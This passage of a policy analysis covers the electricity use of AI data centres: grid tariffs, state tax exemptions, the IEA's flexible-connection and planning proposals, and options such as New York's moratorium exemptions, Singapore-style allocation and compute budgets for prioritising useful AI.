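Federal rules cover only part of the problem. In 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM to clarify how it treats data centres built beside power plants and which costs they must pay. Several technology companies have signed a non-binding federal pledge to limit the effect of their demand on other customers' bills. A federal law signed on 3 December 2026 speeds up permits for power plants and other infrastructure. Data centres seldom need federal permits, so states and towns will still decide most cases.

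Fair tariffs are unlikely to reduce AI's electricity use much. A 500 MW site costs $20 to $25 billion including its chips, so a $300 million grid charge adds a little over 1%. Hydro-Québec, Québec's public utility, has gone further, proposing a rate for data centres above 5 MW that is about double what large customers pay now. That might add 5 to 10% to the cost of running AI there. Québec's electricity is almost all hydropower, so the higher rate could leave more clean power for homes and factories, but it could also push data centres to dirtier grids.

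### Tax breaks for data centres

At least 37 American states offer tax incentives to attract data centres, often by exempting servers and chips from sales tax. These incentives can be worth as much as a site's electricity. If a 1 GW site buys $30 billion of equipment and replaces it after five years, a 6% sales tax would come to $1.8 billion, or $360 million a year, about the same as the site's electricity bill at $60 per MWh.

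That exemption is a subsidy of about $59 per MWh when spread over the 6.1 TWh the site might use in a year. For a site that runs on gas power, it would offset a carbon price of nearly $150 a tonne. Hochul wants New York to repeal its exemptions for very large data centres. A repeal would not favour clean power over gas, and a state acting alone would lose projects to its neighbours. But states could stop subsidising growth and gain revenue without designing a new tax or cap.

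### The IEA's alternative

The IEA prefers to manage growth. It proposes that governments plan data-centre connections and power investment together, reward data centres for being flexible, and remove barriers to using AI in the energy industry.

Better planning starts with the queue for grid connections, where operators can require larger deposits from developers and take back capacity that companies reserve but do not use, so that serious projects move ahead of speculative ones. Governments can speed up permits and steer data centres towards places with spare capacity. They can also change tariffs so that other customers do not pay for grid upgrades that data centres need.

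A site can join the grid sooner with a flexible, or non-firm, connection, which allows the operator to restrict its supply at busy times. During these restrictions, the site can run on batteries, turn down its cooling, or postpone some work. The IEA calculates that if data centres were flexible for 0.1 to 1% of the year, or 9 to 88 hours, existing power systems could accommodate all the new data centres expected by 2035. Companies that rent out space often cannot see which of their tenants' jobs could wait, and many contracts penalise interruptions. Faster connection is a better reward than a payment for using less power, because opening a few months earlier is worth far more to most developers.

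This approach mainly protects the grid and people's bills. It can avoid some environmental harm, because a utility that can identify speculative projects will not build gas plants to serve them. Flexible sites also reduce the need for plants that run only at peak times. But the same measures help data centres open sooner and run for the other 99% of the year, when the extra power often comes from gas or coal. The IEA still expects data-centre emissions to double by 2035. Ireland has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because its new connection policy requires generation on or near the site, which protects the electricity supply but may well burn gas. Its separate rule on renewable supply does more to cut emissions.

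Managed growth would therefore also need a carbon price or a strict clean-supply rule to limit environmental costs. A carbon price would likewise need managed growth, since it would not by itself stop households from paying for a data centre's substation.

### Giving some uses priority

Putting useful AI ahead of trivial AI requires a way to tell them apart. New York's moratorium already contains a simple rule. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the moratorium exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including quantum computing and biomedical work. Officials can check a building's owner and main purpose without reading anyone's messages.

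The rule fits specialised buildings much better than ordinary cloud sites. A hospital that rents AI from a cloud company may depend on a building that also serves advertisers, and that building would not qualify. "Research" is especially hard to define, because AI companies probably use much of their own computing for experiments. Unless officials restrict the exemption to universities and public bodies, a company could present a huge chatbot development site as a research centre.

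Competitive allocation, as in Singapore, gives officials more control. They can compare whole projects, choose those with better efficiency, cleaner power or wider public benefits, and write the companies' promises into the permit. Once the servers are running, officials can easily check efficiency and clean supply, but a promise to serve hospitals or scientists is much harder to enforce. The process also favours companies that write good applications.

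Wiesner and colleagues would let policy require that intensive uses of AI be justified against the UN's development goals or similar standards, with regular reviews of their costs and benefits. A regulator could do this for a handful of gigawatt sites but not for millions of customers. The compute budgets they propose would not require a regulator to judge each request. A university might receive a yearly computing allowance, measured by the cloud companies that already meter its use. Letting the university sell what it did not need would earn it money, but ability to pay would again determine who used the computing. Without sales, some of the allowance would go unused.

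Operators could also rank jobs by urgency instead of value. The IEA suggests labels that show how long a job can wait. On an evening when power is short, a data centre could pause model training and keep a hospital's service running. Customers would choose the label and pay less for jobs that could wait, so nobody would have to judge which jobs are worth more. The labels would reduce demand when power is short but hardly change the yearly total.

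A grid operator with a fixed amount of capacity to allocate could reserve part of it. For example, it could set aside 40 MW of a 200 MW allocation for hospitals, universities and electric heating, and auction the other 160 MW to any bidder. This would protect those users without requiring officials to examine how the winning bidders used their power.
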